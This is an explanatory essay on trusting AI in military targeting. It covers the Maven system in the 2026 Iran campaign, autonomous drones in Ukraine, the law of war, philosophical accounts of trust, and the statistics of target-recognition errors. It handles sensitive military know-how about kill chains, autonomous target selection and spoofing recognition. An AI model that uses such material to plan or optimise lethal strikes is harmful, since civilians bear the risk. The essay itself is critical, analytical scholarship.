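# Trusting AI with military decisions: ethics, data quality and human responsibility

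## What armed forces delegate to AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many jobs, from sorting intelligence reports to flying aircraft. Questions of trust are most serious in targeting, which means deciding what to attack, when, and with which weapon. Two kinds of system do part of this work. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options for a human to accept or reject. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Using either is a form of *delegation*, which means giving a machine all or part of a task that a human decision-maker would otherwise perform. The United States relied on a decision-support system called Maven in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In July 2026, according to Ukrainian investigators, a Russian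 drone whose software had picked the target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

### One targeting decision, step by step

A targeting decision passes through roughly seven steps: finding an object, identifying it, nominating it as a target, vetting the nomination, approving an attack, carrying out the strike and assessing the result. Armed forces divide and name these steps differently. According to Outlook India (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes a "kill chain" that runs from finding and tracking a target to choosing a means of attack and assessing its effect.

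Armed forces can use AI at each of these steps, and the Maven Smart System is the best-documented example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main industry partner. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the later figure at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated this from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

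Finding a missile launcher under trees at the edge of a town requires a sensor to pass over it and someone to notice it in the image. Noticing it used to be the bottleneck. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which learn from example images to recognise classes of object, scan the video and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher.

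The label on the box is a guess at what the object is, so an analyst confirms or rejects it. The analyst can also use the same map to see what other sensors have recorded at that spot. Before Maven, those records sat in separate systems, and some reached the analyst as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that staff spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

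In the next step, nomination, the launcher goes on a list of proposed targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how commanders use Maven together with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to generate target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank the entries by strategic importance. The launcher's rank affects how soon anyone looks at it.

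Vetting a target means checking whether the intelligence is recent, whether the object is a lawful target, and who lives next to it. Maven shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations in the same interface, and its language-model tools can work through documents that a user uploads, but neither feature brings an old map up to date.

An authorized officer then approves the attack, after software has narrowed the options again. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before giving the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Guidance software may steer the weapon during the strike. Afterwards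 the user watches the effects through the sensor feeds, and the launcher goes back into the queue if it survived. The system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare.

The software determines which of many thousands of objects an officer sees, in what order, and beside which alternatives. Formally, humans still make every important decision, since they check the labels, judge the nominations, choose among the ranked options and give the order. But if the vision model misses a launcher, no yellow box appears around it, and an analyst working from the boxes has no particular reason to look there.

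The evidence that Maven speeds this work up is fairly good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the American targeting cell of the Iraq invasion with about 20 people, where the older cell had more than two thousand. CSIS also concludes that Maven can make decisions faster without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures do not support the claim about rigour and judgement. They measure volume, staff and time, and include no error rate for Maven or for the people it replaced.

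### Assisting a decision-maker and replacing one

A ranked target list is the clearest case of assistance because it has no effect until a person acts on it. There is no attack if the officer doubts the list or is too busy to act.

Some drones divide control between a pilot and software. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a small attack drone that a pilot flies through its onboard camera. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), an onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator finds and designates a target and the software keeps the drone locked on even after jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides in Ukraine use it routinely.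 The pilot still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone, no matter who enters the area in the last seconds.

With a weapon that picks its own target, people choose the area, the launch time and the kind of object to look for, and the software compares what the weapon's sensors detect with that description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, says that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Unlike with a target list, the attack goes ahead if nobody does anything after launch.

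Whether a weapon belongs in this category depends on who or what chooses its target, not on whether it flies without a pilot. Outlook India points out that a drone may navigate on its own through heavy jamming and still need an operator to approve the target.

The second case differs only slightly from the third, and much of the difference is software. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the same family of simple image-recognition tools lets a drone navigate, fly to a target or choose one by itself. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on and hit it while the pilot kept hands off the controls. The ministry told reporters that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That assurance is weaker than it may appear, because a person can decide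 to switch the system on without deciding to hit a particular vehicle.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort these arrangements by a person's place relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for someone to approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, it proceeds by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With humans *out of* the loop, it attacks with nobody able to intervene.

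The terms are useful, but states have never agreed on them as legal categories. Even the broader category of lethal autonomous weapons has no generally accepted definition, according to the UN's disarmament office, as cited in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The loop terms also describe a moment in a weapon's use better than they describe the weapon. A last-mile drone has a human in the loop while the pilot is designating the target, but if jamming then cuts the link, it has none for the rest of the flight. The terms also don't indicate how well the human does their part, since an officer who spends a day on a target and one who spends twenty seconds on it are both in the loop.

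The law of war starts with the duties of the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, and three of these matter most.

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
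- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles, but they are hard to meet. An officer working from a ranked list can ask what a single object is, who is near it, and whether attacking it is worth the harm. Someone who launches a weapon that picks its own target has to answer the same questions in advance, for every object that might match the profile and for whenever the weapon might find it. Outlook India notes that those answers can be wrong because the software may misidentify a vehicle, civilians may enter the area, or a person's status may change before the weapon arrives.

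### How far practice had gone in 2026

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports US Central Command's claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. CSIS credits Maven with helping to make this pace possible and says it was ten times what US forces could have managed before. The White House's 8 April count put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

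The 86-second figure is based on the number of targets struck, and planners can prepare an opening list long before the first aircraft takes off, so it does not measure how long anybody had to think about each target. The totals also do not show how many of the targets a vision model found first, or how many an analyst looked at closely. Senior officials have confirmed on the record that US forces used Maven and other AI tools in the campaign, and what those tools do in general. The counts come from the US government. The White House called every target a legitimate military one, but news organisations reported wrecked civilian buildings, and one strike on the first day killed more than 170 people at a girls' school in Minab. It remains unclear what part, if any, AI played in that strike.

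The Zaporizhzhia case concerns a much smaller machine. On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing Russian drones flew into the city, which lies close to the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building near a petrol station and exploded among people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The claim that software had chosen the target comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them was transmitting. They contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of object to recognise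 and attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the software had picked the final aim point, probably the propane tanks.

Nvidia identified the modules in the newspaper's photographs as its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. But the photographs show two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The missing antenna proves little by itself, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, because a drone without one could be following a preprogrammed route. The evidence that the drone chose its target is therefore mostly its code, and the descriptions of the code come from the Ukrainian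 side. Kateryna Bondar, a military-AI analyst in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, though in Rzeczpospolita's version of her remarks she said this would be true if the findings hold up.

Even if they do, the delegated choice may have been a narrow one. Meduza reports that the operators programmed the petrol station as the target and the software chose the tanks within it, but Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The drone missed because it failed to clear the apartment building on its approach. The immediate cause of the three deaths was therefore a flying error, which more accurate recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy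 Research Institute, who said in December that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have tried to cause more of these errors by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks.

There is much less evidence for an older case, on the Ukrainian side. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had launched ten quadcopters with no link to any operator. They flew three to five kilometres to the front, where an AI model began searching for targets and attacking them, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No recording of the attacks exists, and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test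 himself. The Slovenian report *Potrjeno* (2026) adds that the scene resembled others in which ordinary drones had killed soldiers. The resemblance suggests that drones killed these soldiers too, but they could have been ordinary drones, which were hunting soldiers along the same front.

Kokhanovskyy described a single test that nobody repeated on a wider scale. Ukrainian officials at the same press event said that their rules forbid AI from making the final decision to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. The two statements may be compatible, because *Potrjeno* describes the ban as applying to attacks on people, and Fedorov said the Crimean tests targeted fuel storage and military equipment.

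## What it means to trust a machine

An officer who approves a strike from a ranked target list depends on the software that ranked it. In ordinary speech, we would say the officer trusts the software, but philosophers disagree about whether such dependence counts as trust. The answer affects whether, before acting, the officer should examine the software itself or the people who built it, tested it and feed it data.

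*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will perform as needed, regardless of how one feels about it. *Trust* is a willingness to depend on another when doing so is risky, and on some accounts it also requires believing in the other's goodwill or commitment. Much of the debate about trusting machines is about this belief.

Philosophers often treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. People tend to leave out the X when they ask whether officers trust Maven. An officer vetting a missile launcher at the edge of a town may trust the software to show where friendly units are, but not to tell a launcher from a crane. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposed a version in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, which B could then harm. When an officer trusts targeting software in this sense, much of what the officer puts at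 risk belongs to other people. The families living beside the launcher have the most to lose, and they have not agreed to trust anybody. According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), armed forces need their own personnel, the public and their allies to trust these systems, but those groups do not include the families.

### Reliance, goodwill and betrayal

For Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which gives them the chance to betray that trust, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. People can also go on relying where they no longer trust. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have to keep buying there, and they may rely on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down.

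Suppose the launcher was a crane and the strike killed its driver. The software had no will towards the officer, good or bad, so on Baier's account the officer relied on it much as the neighbours relied on Kant. In *Trust*, Baier (1991) also argued that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. In John Updike's story "Trust Me", a mother slaps her husband after he endangers their son. Baier compared her to a well-programmed robot, because the boy could count on her to attack anyone who harmed him. But trustworthy people also use discretion, sometimes in surprising ways, and those who trust them give them the benefit of the doubt.

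Writing about organisations in 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In their account, people base trust on the other's ability (competence at the task), benevolence (wishing the truster well) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). Because benevolence is only one of these grounds, their account leaves more room for trust in machines, which someone might be willing to depend on for their ability alone.

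In *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for people who test American military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) report that research is converging on nearly the same three elements. An officer could test a targeting adviser's ability on known cases, and its integrity by checking whether its rankings follow the rules that bind the officer. Benevolence is harder to apply. Razin and Alexander describe it as the expectation that the trustee supports or shares the truster's goal. But a ranking algorithm has only the objective its developers gave it, so the officer has to find out what that objective is.

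### Whether anyone can trust software at all

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can trust AI. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He describes three accounts of trust. On what he calls the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do a particular thing, whatever their motive. On the affective account, it means expecting them to act out of goodwill. On the normative account, it means expecting them to act out of a commitment to do what they ought to do.

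The rational, affective and normative accounts of trust all require A to have confidence in B, to believe B competent and to be vulnerable to what B does. Ryan accepts that AI can meet those conditions. The affective and normative accounts also require B to have a suitable motive and to be capable of betraying A. He thinks AI fails these further conditions because it has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible. AI therefore meets only the rational account, which he says describes reliance rather than trust.

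The argument depends mostly on its last step, that prediction without goodwill doesn't count as trust. Anyone who defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable has little reason to accept that. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics in this debate, also objects that people say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck. A theory on which they are all mistaken has to explain why. Ryan's explanation is that people treat machines as if they were human, so I don't think everyday usage settles much either way.

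*Beyond the algorithm* sets out a more useful alternative from the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, which are set by its designers' intentions and its history of successful performance. Goodwill adds to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. On this view, an AI adviser built to find launchers fails an obligation when it misses them, but it has no obligation to spare the families next door unless someone has made that part of its function.

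### The people behind the machine, and the contract

One reply to Ryan accepts his conclusion about machines and places trust in the people and institutions behind them. In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command from the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) use "trust" loosely to mean positive expectations about a system's behaviour, without assuming anything about its motives. They add that in more mature uses, trust is likely to extend to the provider as well as the system. They consider trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest kind to achieve and arguably the most critical.

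The officer with the launcher depends on analysts to delete old entries, on developers to report known failures, and on testers to have tried the software in towns as well as deserts. Any of them could betray the officer in Baier's full sense, for instance by hiding a flaw to protect a sale. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whether or not the product deserves it.

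An officer who trusts the institution behind a tool still has to judge the tool itself, because honest and careful people sometimes build software that doesn't work. The officer can't tell from trust in them whether a particular label is right. American service members seem to consider both the institution and the tool. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that their trust in AI partners depends on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

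Another reply bases trust on a contract instead of goodwill. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in an AI system by a contract, explicit or implicit, that the person expects the system to uphold. This expectation can be wrong because, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) explains, it may have no connection to the system's actual trustworthiness. Trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

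*Trust in AI: Interpretability is not necessary or sufficient* (2022) turns the idea into a score. For a model *f* and a contract *C*, the score is the evaluator's subjective estimate of the likelihood that the model will succeed on the contract, given the available evidence *E* about its behaviour. In symbols:

T(*f*, *C*) = P(*f* succeeds on *C* | *E*)

A targeting staff might write one contract requiring every object in the adviser's top ten to be a military vehicle, and another requiring every entry to be based on imagery less than a month old. The adviser could score 0.9 on the vehicle contract and 0.2 on the imagery contract, so a single figure for "trust in the adviser" would mean very little.

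Nobody can evaluate a system against a contract they forgot to write. According to Baier, a contract gives assurance of specific actions, whereas a person who invites trust gives assurance that the other's welfare is in good hands, including in situations neither of them has listed.

### A system that hits its targets and ignores civilians

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how people use words related to trust and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliability and capability make up *performance trust*, while sincerity and ethics make up *moral trust*. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses this distinction to describe a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby.

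A system that makes unlawful attacks can score higher on an ordinary performance test than one that avoids them. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles come into range, and 20 of them are so close to homes that proportionality forbids an attack. System A fires at all 100 and hits 95, including 19 of the 20 near homes. System B fires only at the other 80 and hits 76. Both hit 95 per cent of what they fire at, but a test that counts destroyed vehicles puts A well ahead, by 95 to 76, even though 19 of A's hits are unlawful attacks.

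Wood concludes that it is a mistake to ask which system is more trustworthy, because the question puts different qualities on one scale. He adds that trust can depend on the mission. Peacekeepers may deeply distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular unit fighting a comparable army would trust. But a different mission would not make System A trustworthy near people's homes. The regular unit is also bound by proportionality, and its commander has no better reason than the peacekeepers to trust A there.

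One could argue that moral trust is only performance trust in a harder task, since A would measurably fail a contract to "destroy vehicles where an attack is lawful". This argument works for restraint that designers can specify, such as holding fire when people are within a certain distance. It is weaker for proportionality, because someone must decide what harm would be excessive before the system can be scored. It is weaker still for sincerity, since Wood thinks it unclear how an AI could be sincere at all.

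Advisory software can have the same defect, and the defect may be harder to notice. If the software ranks launchers by strategic importance alone, it may rank a launcher beside a clinic above one in an empty field. The officer sees a list that looks sensible, and nothing on it shows that the ranking ignored the clinic.

### Why a track record is thin evidence

In a 2018 paper, "Trust but Verify", and the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks examined when soldiers could trust autonomous weapons. They distinguish *thin* trust, based on knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, from *thick* trust, based on knowing why it will do it. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation. A soldier who knows a comrade's reasons can anticipate what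 that comrade will do in a new situation.

The weapons that Roff and Danks discuss can plan and adapt to changing conditions, so they fit neither case. Their behaviour varies too much for thin trust, and they have no human beliefs or desires through which a soldier could understand them. More autonomy therefore reduces trust, at least for the near-future machines the argument concerns. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a novel situation without understanding what it prioritises. He added that researchers know how to build systems that are reliable in a particular context, but not necessarily ones that recognise when the context has changed.

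A long record of success does not remove this problem. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust based only on past performance as naive, because it only assumes that the future will resemble the past. This objection is strongest for a weapon that plans its own route to a goal, and weaker for a drone that keeps its camera on a vehicle its pilot has chosen, where a commander may need only thin trust. A targeting adviser also seems to need less trust than a weapon, since an officer can reject a bad nomination, but only if the officer recognises that it is bad.

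The slides suggest three ways to build thicker trust: giving the machine a specialised handler, training it with the whole unit, and changing development and procurement so that everyone understands what the system is for. A British defence training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, lists the proposals as better training, transparent design and continuing evaluation. It omits the handler, which was the most distinctive idea.

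### Users as handlers

Wood develops the handler idea using the example of military dogs. Soldiers trust these dogs with dangerous tasks, even though the dogs sometimes disobey and their handlers don't understand how a dog's brain works. The handlers have spent enough time with their dogs to sense when they are likely to misbehave.

Wood wants the people who will use an AI system to gain the same familiarity by taking part in its training. They would learn what data it trains on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it, and answer for the result. They would also stay with the system through repair and have some say in its retraining.

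Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. Networked software can repeat a mistake across many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. A handler also has to look for different warning signs, because software errs through programming faults, jamming or corrupted data rather than fear or frenzy. Attachment to the machine is another danger. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the program and loading the program into a replaceable machine before each deployment.

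Wood's argument is weakest where it moves from familiarity to prediction. Wood acknowledges in a note that pet owners, despite their familiarity with their animals, do not always predict their behaviour well, and that handlers will also need some technical knowledge. Familiarity could therefore increase a handler's confidence faster than it improves the handler's judgement. Wood also wants handlers to regard their systems as collaborators like dogs, whereas Razin and Alexander list seeing animal qualities in machines among the biases that distort trust.

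The proposal also works better for a small team with one machine than for a headquarters. Maven's tens of thousands of users could hardly all have attended the training of its models. And if a developer replaces a model, a handler's feel for the old one may not apply to the new one.

### Advice that no commander would have thought of

A handler learns to notice when a system is about to make a mistake, but that skill helps little when good advice looks exactly like a mistake. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson calls the quality behind such advice "unpredictable brilliance".

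His example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, said that humans never played such a move because it was bad. AlphaGo's analysis gave a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have chosen it. Commentators later identified it as the move that won the game.

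Simpson expects military decision-support systems to make surprising recommendations. One might propose sending a tank into a town, although doctrine calls for infantry on foot because enemy infantry can easily destroy tanks in narrow streets. The software may have calculated that the town has almost no enemy infantry and that the tank can reach a crucial bridge in time, but the commander may see only the recommendation. The commander then risks losing a decisive advantage by rejecting it or getting the crew killed by accepting it. A commander who accepts only advice that already seems sound will use few of the surprising moves that would make the system most valuable.

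A commander can judge a system partly by its record. Simpson agrees that the commander should have trained with the system, but says that this reduces the need for trust without eliminating it. The enemy in an exercise is not the real enemy, who will adapt. A good overall record may also be a poor guide to the system's surprising recommendations. For example, a system with a 95 per cent success rate over 1,000 recommendations would have failed 50 times. If 20 of its recommendations were surprising, all 20 could be among those failures.

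Go has fixed rules and a clear result, so a later version of AlphaGo could learn by playing itself 4.9 million times. A military staff cannot fight a battle repeatedly against its actual opponent, and even after the battle, nobody can find out what would have happened under the rejected plan. AlphaGo also had the simple objective of maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In war, someone has to decide how the software should weigh victory against the lives of civilians and its own side's soldiers.

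Baier's account helps explain why the problem is so hard to solve. When we trust people, we give them discretion and wait to see how a surprising decision turns out, because we believe in their goodwill and competence. To benefit from a machine's unpredictable brilliance, a commander would have to show it the same patience, even though it can't have goodwill and its competence is in doubt in such cases.

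A partial solution is to break the recommendation into claims that people can check. If the software can report that it predicts no enemy infantry in the town, the commander can send a reconnaissance drone to look. The commander can then verify the facts the plan depends on, even though the plan itself may still be surprising. Checking takes time, and it works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation. Razin and Alexander cite research showing that users often do not examine explanations critically, and that the appearance of transparency alone can increase their trust.

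Simpson concludes that commanders have a duty to follow the machine insofar as its plan would better achieve their objective and reduce risk to their personnel and civilians, *and* their military knows this. The second condition is hard to meet since, by his own argument, nobody can know in advance whether a particular surprising plan is better than the human alternatives. The duty would therefore have to rest on the system's general reliability, which is the weakest evidence available for the kind of plan that prompted his argument.

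### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a state of the person who trusts. *Trustworthiness* consists of the properties of a system, and of the organisation behind it, that justify trusting it. Either can exist without the other, as when an officer trusts a bad adviser or ignores a good one. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how well the system performs in the current conditions.

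Calibrating trust is therefore a different aim from increasing it. If a system performs badly, showing users how badly should make them trust it less. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* notes that a user's ability to judge an AI system can at best improve how that person uses it, so calibration does not improve the machine itself.

Razin and Alexander illustrate the danger of too much trust with the American Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three friendly aircrew. The operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had learned in training to trust the system rather than question it. Tests before the war had included a few intercepts of aircraft,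 tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. The operators' trust suited the system's performance against missiles but was far too high when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

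## Why accuracy alone does not make a system trustworthy

Any accuracy figure depends on which cases it includes. Patriot's record in 2003 looks perfect if one counts only the missiles, but much worse if one includes the friendly aircraft it shot down. Two systems with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes, so an officer who hears that a targeting system is "95 per cent accurate" still can't tell how many of its alarms are false.

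### Counting errors

Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles in satellite images, and 100 of them are missile launchers. It either flags a vehicle as a launcher or ignores it. A launcher that it flags is a true positive (TP), and any other vehicle that it flags is a false positive (FP). A launcher that it misses is a false negative (FN), and any other vehicle that it ignores is a true negative (TN). Engineers build four common measures from these counts:

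- **Accuracy** is the share of all vehicles that the software gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- **Sensitivity** is the share of the launchers that it flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- **Specificity** is the share of the other vehicles that it ignores: TN / (TN + FP).
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of the flagged vehicles that really are launchers: TP / (TP + FP).

If the software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the counts are as follows.

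| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles, so it is about 95 per cent accurate. But only 90 of the 585 vehicles it flags are launchers, which gives a positive predictive value of about 15 per cent. Someone who fired at every flagged vehicle would hit 495 lorries, buses and other vehicles to destroy 90 launchers. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate and would find no launchers.

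The positive predictive value is so low because launchers are rare. Their share of all the vehicles, here 1 per cent, is the *base rate*. A small error rate among 9,900 ordinary vehicles produces many more flags than a high success rate among 100 launchers. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *p*:

Positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If an analyst uses the same software at a depot where 100 of the 200 vehicles are launchers, it will flag 90 launchers and five other vehicles. Its positive predictive value is now about 95 per cent, although the software has not changed. To reach even 90 per cent among the original 10,000 vehicles, it could raise no more than ten false alarms, which would require a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

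The software can still be very useful because it narrows 10,000 vehicles to 585 while keeping 90 of the 100 launchers. A flag is therefore a good reason to look again, but a very bad reason to fire. Suppose an analyst then reviews the 585 vehicles with the same sensitivity and specificity as the software. If the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the analyst will correctly confirm 81 launchers and wrongly confirm about 25 other vehicles, raising the positive predictive value to about 77 per cent. But both might well mistake a lorry carrying a long pipe under a tarpaulin for a launcher, and people don't always check a machine's suggestions carefully.

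In *War and Technology*, French, a professor of ethics, describes a system with the opposite fault. Her child's summer camp used facial recognition to pick out photographs for parents. It flagged six pictures as showing her child, and four of them did. She found 61 pictures of her child herself, so the system's positive predictive value was about 67 per cent but its sensitivity was only about 7 per cent. One of the two wrong pictures showed a different child, and the other showed only trees and other objects. French admits that this is an unscientific case study, but it illustrates her point that a machine can make mistakes that no reasonable person would make. A person checking for the usual human mistakes may not look for these.

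### Scores and thresholds

Recognition software usually gives each object a score, which a person or program then uses to decide whether to flag it. The scores are well *calibrated* if about 80 per cent of the cases scored as 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. Military identification depends on similar statements of confidence. Frank Whitworth, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), explained "positive identification" as telling a decision-maker how confident he was in distinguishing a combatant from a noncombatant.

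A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A program that gave all 10,000 vehicles a score of 1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, since 1 per cent of them are launchers, but it wouldn't help an analyst find one. Calibration can also fail when a model is used somewhere new. Suppose developers calibrate a model on images in which half the vehicles are launchers. If a vehicle's appearance earns it a score of 80 per cent, that appearance has raised the odds that it is a launcher from even to 4 to 1. Where only 1 per cent of vehicles are launchers, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same appearance raises them to only 4 to 99. The model still gives a score of 80 per cent, but the real probability is about 4 per cent.

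French discusses an imagined system from an article by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson. It warns a soldier that three men are approaching from a kilometre away, rates them 59 per cent likely to be hostile, and offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a drone, or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson worry that soldiers will treat 59 per cent as certainty, and they recommend teaching soldiers more statistics. French replies that the label "hostile" is itself a problem. A system could report the men's location, activity and appearance and leave the soldier to judge whether they are hostile. Her objection holds even for a soldier who understands statistics well, because the score reduces to one number evidence that the soldier might have read differently. And if the score is well calibrated, 41 of every 100 such warnings will be about people who are not hostile.

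Someone also has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which the software raises a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more launchers. Developers can reduce both kinds of error with a better model or better data, but not by moving the threshold.

Decision theory offers a rule for setting it. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a launcher, *B* the benefit of striking a real one, and *C* the cost of striking something else, with both measured against not striking at all. The expected benefit of a strike is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Striking pays when the benefit is larger, which means when:

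*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a wrong strike is as bad as a right one is good, and 90 per cent if it is nine times as bad. For the 585 flagged vehicles, where *p* is about 15 per cent, firing at all of them would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong strike were less than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. An officer who fired at every flagged vehicle would be acting on that valuation, which few people would accept if they saw it written down.

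### Why the law of war does not reduce to this sum

Under the rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh a wrongful death. If the suspected target is a senior commander instead of a lone lorry driver, *B* is higher, so the required probability is lower. A civilian who resembles someone important would therefore have less protection than one who does not. The principle of distinction does not allow this trade-off. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

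Making *C* very large would not fix the rule, because the threshold would then approach 100 per cent and a commander could never fire at anything.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the rule permits an attack when the object is 95 per cent likely to be a launcher. But if a drone could fly past in five minutes and identify the object, the duty to verify the target would require the attacker to send it first. Proportionality can also rule out an attack even when the officer is certain that the object is a launcher.

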